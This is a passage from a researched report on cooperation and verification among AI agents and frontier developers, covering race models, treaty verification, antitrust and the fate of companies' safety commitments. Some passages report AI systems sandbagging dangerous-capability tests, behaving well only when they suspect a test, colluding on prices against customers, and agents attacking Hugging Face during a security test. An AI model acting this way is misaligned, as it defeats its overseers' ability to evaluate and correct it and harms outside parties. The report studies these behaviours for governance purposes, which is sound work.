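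These rules concern honesty more than cooperation. An agent could follow them and still defect in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as it didn't promise to cooperate. In each document, a company also makes an explicit commitment about how its product is disposed to act, which outsiders can check only by observing the product's behaviour. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training method may explain why its leading models behave so much alike, but concedes that comparing finished models can't establish the cause.

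A readiness to cooperate with other agents can also harm outsiders. Affonso cites a 2020 study in which Emilio Calvano and co-authors found that simple pricing programs learned to collude at customers' expense without being programmed to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together in July to attack the AI company Hugging Face during a security test.

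### Why dispositions are hard to certify

The owner of a trading agent might want proof that another company's agent will send clean files. A tester could put that agent through many dilemmas and certify the result. Since copies of an agent are identical, one certificate could cover thousands, which is impossible with people. But it would cover only the version tested, and only under similar instructions. The Minis in Affonso's study show how much a certificate for one version could mislead a buyer of the next version.

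Models in these experiments also responded to small changes in the test, such as the length of the visible history, the number of rounds, and whether a person or a device would decide on a repayment. Piche and colleagues found that even the format in which a model had to state its move could affect its behaviour. A certificate based on one wording may therefore be weak evidence of how a model would negotiate in ordinary emails.

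Tests can also miss rare defections. If an agent cooperates in all of 300 independent tests, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that it defects less than about 1 per cent of the time in situations of that kind. An agent that defects only when the stakes are exceptional could pass every test, because testers can't easily offer such stakes convincingly.

The agent may also recognise the test. A model that cooperated only when it suspected a test would be wrongly certified as cooperative. Piche and colleagues removed the name of the prisoner's dilemma and the usual labels for its moves because the game had probably appeared in the models' training data. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish records of evaluations from records of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

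One answer is to hide occasional tests among an agent's real deals. If the agent can't tell them apart, its conduct in the tests should be a fair sample of its conduct elsewhere. But an agent that knows about the hidden tests, and expects its developer to retrain it if it fails one, has a selfish reason to behave well in every deal. The tests would then deter misconduct through the risk of being caught and retrained, and the owner would get clean files without learning whether the agent would send them if it believed no one was watching.

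## Models of the race between developers and the means of checking compliance

### How a race differs from a repeated game

The risk of being caught deters a party only if others can still respond once they have caught it. In a race between AI developers, they may not be able to, because the first to build AGI could take most of the prize and only a few generations of models may separate today's systems from that point. A developer that holds back while a rival cheats might never get a round in which to retaliate. The harm could also spread further than in the prisoner's dilemma used so far, where a defector hurts only the other player. A disaster at one developer could hurt all the others and the public.

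*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: impatience, danger that falls on others, and competition for first place. An agreement between developers can reduce the competition and make each developer take account of the danger it poses to the others, but it gives them no new reason to care about the danger to everyone else.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

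Most later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated in 2013 and published in 2016. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the teams' "enmity". If e is 1, a team dislikes a rival's victory as much as a disaster.

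Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own, and that all choose safety s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now less safe by d. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(ne),

or at full safety if this is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Extra teams add to the danger because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe.

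Halving the enmity between developers, meaning how much each minds a rival winning, doubles the level of safety, up to the maximum. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the idea of enmity to study a promise by developers to share extreme profits. Such a promise would reduce enmity.

In this model, the risk is higher when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing. If μ and e are still 1 and everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team can set its safety level no higher than its lead over the second. That lead averages 1/(n + 1) with n teams, so the risk is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. The risk is the same if each team knows only its own capability.

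The teams in this model choose only once, so none of them can see a rival cutting safety and respond. The model covers knowledge of how strong rivals are but not of whether they are keeping an agreement, so this finding does not count against verification.

### Voluntary commitments and sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds agreements and penalties to a model of a race between two teams. The race lasts 100 rounds on average and the prize is 10,000. The teams also share an income of 4 per round in proportion to their speed. Safe development costs 1 per round, while unsafe development costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast. However, an unsafe team may lose all its gains in a disaster.

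If the risk of disaster is 60 per cent, a team's average payoffs per round are as follows:

| | The other team is safe | The other team is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 61 | 31 |

The type of game depends on the risk. Below 33 per cent, both teams earn more if both are unsafe. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would do better if both were safe, yet unsafe development spreads. Within this range, the game is a prisoner's dilemma up to about 67 per cent and a stag hunt above that, where safety becomes the best reply to safety. Above 78 per cent, safe development spreads without help.

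Han and colleagues simulate how behaviour spreads among 100 teams that tend to copy whoever is earning more and occasionally try something at random. They compare two ways of punishing unsafe teams, both of which slow the offender down.

The first is to punish every unsafe team. If punishment is effective and does the punisher little harm, it suppresses risk-taking even in the low-risk zone, where both teams would gain from taking risks. If punishment slows the punisher as much as the offender, unsafe development remains common in much of the middle zone.

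The second is to punish only teams that have broken a promise. Before the race, each team can sign a pledge to develop safely, which takes effect only if both sign. A team can refuse and race, or refuse but develop safely anyway. It can also sign and cheat, sign and comply, or sign, comply and punish a partner that cheats. Each habit does well at a different level of risk:

- When the risk is low, teams that openly refuse and race come to dominate, and nobody punishes them.
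- In the lower part of the middle zone, signatories that punish cheats dominate.
- At higher levels of risk, teams develop safely without signing anything.

The pledge works in the middle zone because signatories develop unsafely against anyone who doesn't sign. At a 60 per cent risk, a team that refuses to sign gets a payoff of 31 against a signatory, while two signatories get 51 each, before any deduction for making the agreement. An outside institution can punish offenders instead, with similar results. If it slows offenders only half as much, it discourages useful risk-taking less, but it also prevents less unsafe development in the middle zone.

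Commitments have this advantage over blanket punishment only while nobody knows how risky the technology is. A regulator that knew the risk could punish unsafe teams only in the middle zone. Commitments also need effective penalties, since teams that sign and then cheat can survive when punishment is inefficient. In the published version, Han and colleagues stress that a voluntary approach works only with enforcement. They add that in the underlying race, the zone where safety spreads without help disappears as the number of teams grows.

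The result also assumes that partners see every breach and that a disaster harms only the team that took the risk. The second assumption is hard to accept for advanced AI. At a 20 per cent risk, two unsafe teams earn about 62 each per round and two safe teams earn 51, so racing is the better outcome in the model. But if each race carries a single 20 per cent chance of a disaster that also harms the public, racing leaves society worse off when the public's loss is above about 7,100, which is less than the prize. Teams that honestly refuse to sign would still be free to impose that loss.

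### Firms that gain by committing to go slower

Han and colleagues' pledge has no effect unless both teams sign. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and they find that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three work, says that if one firm can convince its rivals that it will invest more in safety and move more slowly, they should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Rivals are unlikely to believe a pledge that outsiders can't check.

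As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts its resources towards speed. Above a critical number, all the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a disaster that another firm caused, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls similar conditions the "suicide region" and argues that well-designed private liability could deter unsafe deployment even there.

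### When danger is enough to stop a race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a lower chance, x, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c, representing the added risk of catastrophe.

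Accelerating against a country that holds back raises the expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, both countries can hold back in equilibrium. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the dividing line is c = 2.

| One country's payoff | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
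| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 3 | 1 |

When c is 3, neither country gains by breaking a mutual slowdown. But if one country accelerates, the other's best reply is to accelerate too, however large c is, because both will suffer the harm anyway. Greater danger can therefore make restraint possible in this model, but it can't guarantee it.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, in each of which AGI fails to arrive with probability p. Suppose that both countries follow grim trigger, accelerating for good once either has done so, and that their earnings before AGI are the same at either pace. A cheat then has an advantage for one round, and gains from it only if AGI arrives in that round. Restraint holds if

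c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

If p is 0.9, c only has to exceed 0.2 instead of 2. This assumes the other country notices cheating at once. If it takes k rounds to notice, the chance that AGI arrives while the cheating country is ahead becomes 1 − pᵏ. With p still at 0.9 and c at 1, restraint holds only if the delay is at most six rounds.

Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a more hopeful result when the danger is great. Only the most advanced system creates risk in their model, so a leading firm that pauses makes itself safer for as long as its rival remains behind. Safety progresses at a fraction g of the firms' top speed, and a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If racing brings disaster at a rate below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a permanent joint slowdown of the kind the paper studies. Above (1 − g)α, endless racing is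 no longer an equilibrium, because even a firm whose rival never slows down gains from a brief pause. Between these two rates, either endless racing or a permanent joint slowdown is possible.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1. If the firms discount the future at a rate of 3 and the rate of disaster is a constant 0.9, a joint slowdown can hold with a lag of up to about 0.61 units of time between building a system and revealing it. If the rate of disaster is 0.6, the lag can be no more than 0.09. Faster disclosure is therefore most valuable when the danger is barely enough to make restraint worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden system causes no harm until its developer deploys it. That assumption is already doubtful, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

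But faster detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider firms that can stop developing but not restart. When news of a stop travels slowly, racing until disaster can become self-enforcing. When it travels quickly, each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. If the firms are also moderately unsure whether the other would ever stop, better monitoring can at first destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, because each firm then loses less by waiting. Still better monitoring restores that equilibrium. An agreement that sets a common date for stopping might reduce the temptation to wait, but only if both sides could check compliance promptly.

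Some leaders of AI companies have described their position as a coordination problem. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." A firm in the right-hand column of the table would give that answer, but so could a firm in the left-hand column, because the answer commits it to nothing.

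### Developers that differ in how much they care about harm

A developer with a cooperative disposition would presumably give more weight to a disaster than its rivals do. These models largely omit such differences. Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same payoffs and perceptions, and list this as a limitation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, though they note in a footnote that restraint would be easier if firms also counted losses to society. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop, but this is a difference in rationality more than in concern for others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come closest to modelling a difference in concern, by including a public developer that puts safety before speed and encourages private firms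 to be more careful.

The RAND example suggests what happens when two countries are unequally concerned about catastrophe. Suppose one country puts the harm from catastrophe at 3 and the other at 1. The second will accelerate whatever the first does, and the first then does better by accelerating too, getting a payoff of 3 instead of 1. If the first has a firm disposition to hold back, it falls behind without reducing the risk, because one accelerating country is enough to create the full risk.

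This pessimistic result comes from treating the danger as all or nothing. In Armstrong et al.'s model, the danger depends on how careful the winner is, so a careful team makes the world safer if it wins. But it is less likely to win, unless it is far enough ahead to keep its lead despite the delay. In both models, a careful developer needs some assurance about its rivals.

### Whether anyone could see a breach

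What inspectors would have to look for depends on the promise. A limit on the size of training runs leaves traces in chips and electricity use, but a promise to test models thoroughly leaves almost none outside the company. The main methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | State of readiness in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External audit | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in a model that the developer submits | Models it doesn't submit, and abilities that the tests fail to bring out | In use, mostly by the developer's choice |
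| On-site evaluator | Progress and risky uses inside the company before release | Work at sites or in teams the evaluator can't enter | Early trials |
| Monitoring of computing hardware | Large data centres and large training runs | Small runs, unregistered chips, and whether the work is safe | Outside observation possible now; secure devices on chips still in development |
| Reporting by staff | Deliberate concealment and broken internal rules | Anything known only to people who stay silent | Possible now, with uneven legal protection |
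| International inspection | False declarations and activity at sites open to inspectors | Undeclared sites and copied software | No inspectorate for AI |

Audits are the most familiar method, but they are limited by what auditors can access. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Felstead points out that the exercise covered only publicly released models, whereas a developer breaking a pause would be working on an unreleased one. Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and co-authors showed that language models, when prompted, could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while still doing well on ordinary tests. As *Against racing to AGI* argues, evaluating risk is much less useful if competition prevents a developer from holding back when the result is bad.

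An evaluator inside the company can follow a model before its release. Fudenberg and Koh note that this shortens the lag that makes cheating attractive, so firms can benefit from committing to admit one. In May 2026, METR published a pilot assessment of the risks from companies' internal use of AI agents, and that September Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit such evaluators. But if a company can choose which meetings and computer systems to open, or can end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding, a rival should give the evaluator's silence little weight.

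Monitoring hardware relies less on a company's cooperation, at least for finding large sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and co-authors, 2024) assesses ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres. Some, such as satellite imagery and energy-use analysis, need little or no access to the suspected country. These can reveal a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing.

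In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what models developers are training. Chips would occasionally store a record of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare these records with the developer's account of its work. They wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a secret run used 1 per cent of the chips at a site and left a record on each, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those chips. Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so they would also have to track chip sales and transfers.

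Limits on computing power also weaken as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a developer could wait two years and then match the performance of a run that just exceeds today's limit, using an eighth of the computing power. An agreement would have to keep lowering its threshold, and smaller runs are easier to hide.

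Staff can report what no outsider would think to look for. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, in 1972 and then built a huge secret weapons programme. Western governments learned much of its scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, but only after he defected in 1989. Secrets may be harder to keep at AI companies, because many of their staff change jobs and know one another. Since January 2026, California has protected some staff of large developers who report catastrophic risks, but protection elsewhere may be weaker. A company can also restrict knowledge of a sensitive project to a few loyal people.

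Inspection under a treaty could combine these methods, but inspectors can miss undeclared sites. Before 1991, Iraq pursued a secret nuclear weapons programme while international inspectors visited the facilities it had declared. Inspectors later gained wider powers in countries that agreed to grant them. AI is a further difficulty because a developer can copy a finished model to another site in hours without removing anything from the first. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) reports its contributors' view that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI.

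In the most detailed assessment of readiness, a 2025 report on verifying international AI agreements, Mauricio Baker and co-authors found that states could eventually check large-scale development through six largely independent approaches, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. But many of the necessary technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested against attempts to defeat them.

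The benefit of combining methods depends heavily on how independent their failures are. Three methods that each catch half of all breaches would together catch seven in eight if their failures were unrelated. But a secret data centre would escape auditors, on-site evaluators and checks based on registered chips, leaving only outside observation and staff reports. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows development but adds instability near the end of the race, when a participant might break out. A report that a rival is close to AGI could plausibly prompt the dash that the agreement was meant to prevent.

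### Antitrust law

Even developers that could verify a joint pause might hesitate to agree to one, because the agreement could violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as automatically illegal, whatever their purpose. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harm to it.

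Felstead applies these rules to four kinds of pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023:

| Kind of pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself to pause after a bad test result | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails | Considerable, because it resembles an agreement to limit output |
| Each developer contracts with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help the developers' case |
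| A law requires the pause | None |

The legal risk is therefore greatest for the contract that would bind developers most firmly to one another, and it disappears when the state imposes the obligation. The clause in OpenAI's charter about assisting a rival project raises the same problem. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting the rival would probably require an agreement with it.

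Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most other safety work between competitors, such as joint testing and sharing incident reports. But companies can't be sure of this, and private plaintiffs and state governments, not just federal agencies, can sue them.

One proposal is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. Under this law, courts judge joint research by the rule of reason, and participants who notify the authorities can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that. The law doesn't cover restrictions on output, so Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger and are transparent, limited in time and open to review. Another proposal is a full exemption for exchanging information about the risks of advanced models, like the one Congress created for cybersecurity threats in 2015. The Law Reform Institute has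 drafted such a bill. It would help with incident reports and shared tests, but its wording covers "information or assistance" and doesn't mention an agreement to stop development.

The antitrust authorities could act faster than Congress. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead proposes new ones with a safe harbour for AI safety research. Companies can also ask the Department of Justice how it would view a particular plan. Neither new guidelines nor the Department's response would bind private plaintiffs, and a later administration could reverse either.

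The rule of reason may also offer a pause less protection than these proposals suggest. In 1978, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that the rule of reason leaves no room for an argument that competition itself is unreasonable. Developers who defended a pause by arguing that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument, so they would be safer with an explicit exemption or a legal requirement to pause.

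Any exemption should be narrow, because a pause that reduces danger can also protect the profits of the leading companies. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect those profits. Felstead's conditions would help a regulator tell whether a pause was reducing danger or just protecting profits, provided that someone outside the companies could confirm the danger that justified the pause and when that danger had passed.

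## What became of AI developers' written commitments

AI developers have made written promises about safety since at least 2018, but outsiders can check very few of them. The promises differ in how clear they are and in what a developer would lose by breaking them.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised, as quoted earlier, to assist a suitable rival that is close to building AGI. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

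The clause is less precise than it looks, because OpenAI could put a rival's chance at 40 per cent when others put it at 60, and nobody could prove OpenAI wrong. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause.

OpenAI might give up less by keeping this promise than by keeping a promise to pause while in the lead. If a rival is likely to win, OpenAI gives up only its remaining chance of winning. But the promise does not require the rival to show restraint in return. A rival might become more careful to qualify for OpenAI's help, but only if it expected OpenAI to keep its word.

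### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what the models could do. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance and no penalty for falling short.

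Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the wording of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple lowest, with four. The results for some of the indicators were as follows:

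| What the companies undertook to do | Companies with public evidence of doing it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information on risks through a forum | 7 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for all the kinds of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

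Companies did well where they had other reasons to act. Describing what a model can do also helps to sell it, and they could satisfy the indicator on joining a forum through membership of a government consortium. They did badly on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9 per cent, but 17 fits the scores they report for individual companies.)

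A company could score low without breaching a commitment, because the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments and have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Scores could also be too generous. A company that made no audio or image models could get full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures.

The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, so outsiders can tell whether signing made a difference.

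### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

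Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, count twelve companies with frameworks of this kind by March 2026. By that count, at least eight of the companies that signed in Seoul still had none a year after the deadline. Elon Musk's company xAI had published only a draft by the deadline and didn't finish its framework until August 2025.

It is much harder to check whether a company follows its framework than whether it has published one. In March 2025, Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety report, calling the release "experimental", and published a report some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians then accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The dispute was partly about what counted as a release. Written agreements are prone to such arguments over definitions, although a company in a hurry might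 well have released the model without a report even if it had promised nothing.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a more specific promise in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain threshold, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advance faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

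Anthropic's commitment was clearer than most promises by developers, but the company tested its own models and could amend the policy. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) describes several shortfalls in the first year. For example, the policy required tests every three months, but the company finished one set three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal and extended the interval to six months. Outsiders know about the lapses mainly because the company disclosed them.

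The policy's first major test came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards. That month, it also amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, reports that some people thought the company was aiming under this standard to stop even sophisticated employees from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. The amendment may have been sensible, but it narrowed the commitment just as the company had to meet it.

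### What changed in version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer promised a pause if safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund compare the old and new texts in detail. The main changes were these:

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If adequate safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic pauses development and deployment | No promise to pause |
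| Stronger safeguards in future | Anthropic adopts them unless rivals lack similar ones | Anthropic adopts them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment by the company | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| First threshold for automating AI research | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | AI compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one |
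| Plans for reducing risk | Required safeguards for each level | A public roadmap of goals that are not "hard commitments" |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections. It also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on a comparison with the risk that other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Reports need review by outside experts only in narrow circumstances. An update in April let the Trust request such a review and approve the reviewers. Another update clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but did not commit it to pausing.

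Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold for automating research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming hard and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 kept only the higher of the two old thresholds for research.

### Anthropic's reasons

When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) said the old one had worked in some respects. It said the old policy had led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months.

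Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it had found that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness. Third, one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report's conclusion that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

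Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have achieved the ASL-3 safeguards, which required many departments to work together, without something like the old policy. The next levels, however, created a problem. The company's leaders thought its models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to prepare in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting its models to a similar degree. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions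 as a result.

Karnofsky also rejects the idea that Anthropic is defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by one developer as an opportunity. But this also happens in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. To rule out that model, he would need to show that these companies would prefer racing even to a slowdown that everybody joined. That is plausible for a company that is behind and hopes to catch up, but he names no companies and gives no evidence about how they would respond to an offer of a joint slowdown.

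### The critics' case

The most direct criticism is that Anthropic broke a promise. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter recalls more than a dozen occasions when employees described the policy as binding. Another claims that people made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, but he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

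He also points out that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But the original exception was much narrower. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic added the broader exception in the second version, in October 2024. The first version therefore gave people better grounds for expecting a pause than the second did.

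A different criticism, from a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, is that a company hasn't committed itself to pause under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time. The commenter is right that the promise was unenforceable, since Anthropic could always amend it. But such a promise may still influence a company's decisions if withdrawing it would hurt the company's reputation or morale.

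Critics also worry about the effect on other developers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some outsiders think no developer's safety commitments are now worth anything, and asks why others should make a commitment if Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without offering more transparency in exchange. They still came to view the change more favourably, because they thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway and preferred that it be honest about this. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

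Anthropic had also promised in the Seoul commitments not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. Dropping the pause from its own policy is hard to reconcile with that promise. No body is responsible for deciding whether Anthropic broke the promise, so the company faces no penalty even if it did.

### Clauses for relaxing safeguards when rivals do

Anthropic and other developers wrote exit clauses into their commitments. These clauses differ in what triggers them and in what the company must do before using them.

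| Policy | When the company may relax or withhold safeguards | What it undertakes to do in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | In an extreme emergency | No detailed procedure |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Make a serious case to the US government for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | No specific steps |
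| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Rivals haven't adopted the stronger safeguards and Anthropic has no clear lead | Explain in a Risk Report how its safeguards compare with rivals' and what it did to encourage regulation |

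METR suggested such a clause when it developed the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, with Karnofsky's help. A developer could keep scaling if others' conduct made the risks unacceptable and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, but it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR wanted to avoid careful developers slowing down while careless ones rushed ahead.

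Meta's 2025 framework has a similar effect because its criterion is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that offers no more help than one already available might not count as dangerous, so a rival's careless release could lower the standard Meta has to meet, even without an exit clause.

### Whether an exit clause works like reciprocity

Reciprocity also allows a player to stop cooperating, and that possibility deters her partner from defecting first. An exit clause can deter rivals in the same way only if they know which of their actions would trigger it, lose something when it is triggered, and can restore cooperation by changing course.

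OpenAI's trigger is the easiest to observe because releases are public. Outsiders may still disagree about whether two sets of safeguards are comparable. Anthropic's 2024 clause was vaguer because it covered a rival that was about to pass a threshold. A company can misjudge a rival's private progress, and the rival can't easily prove the company wrong.

If a developer relaxes its safeguards and speeds up, the rival that triggered the clause may lose some of its lead, but the public and every other developer, including those that kept their commitments, face more danger. In the two-player game, only the player who defected is punished. With many developers, one careless company can also release all the others from their commitments. If each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping adequate safeguards, the chance that all of them do is 81 per cent with two rivals and 35 per cent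 with ten. The clauses also give little detail on when a company would restore the safeguards it had relaxed, so a rival that improved couldn't count on the company to do so in response.

Version 3.0 changes the starting point, which matters even if both versions respond to rivals in the same way. Under the old version, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them. Two developers with that policy would both start by cooperating and could continue. Under the new version, Anthropic adopts the strongest safeguards only after others do, unless it has a clear lead. Two developers with that policy could wait for each other indefinitely, each getting 1 per round instead of 2 in the game used here. To end the wait, one would have to go first or both would have to agree to move together.

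Anthropic did add one promise closer to useful reciprocity. If it has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a similar cost. This could spread cheap improvements through the industry, but it is less likely to help with safeguards that only some companies can afford.

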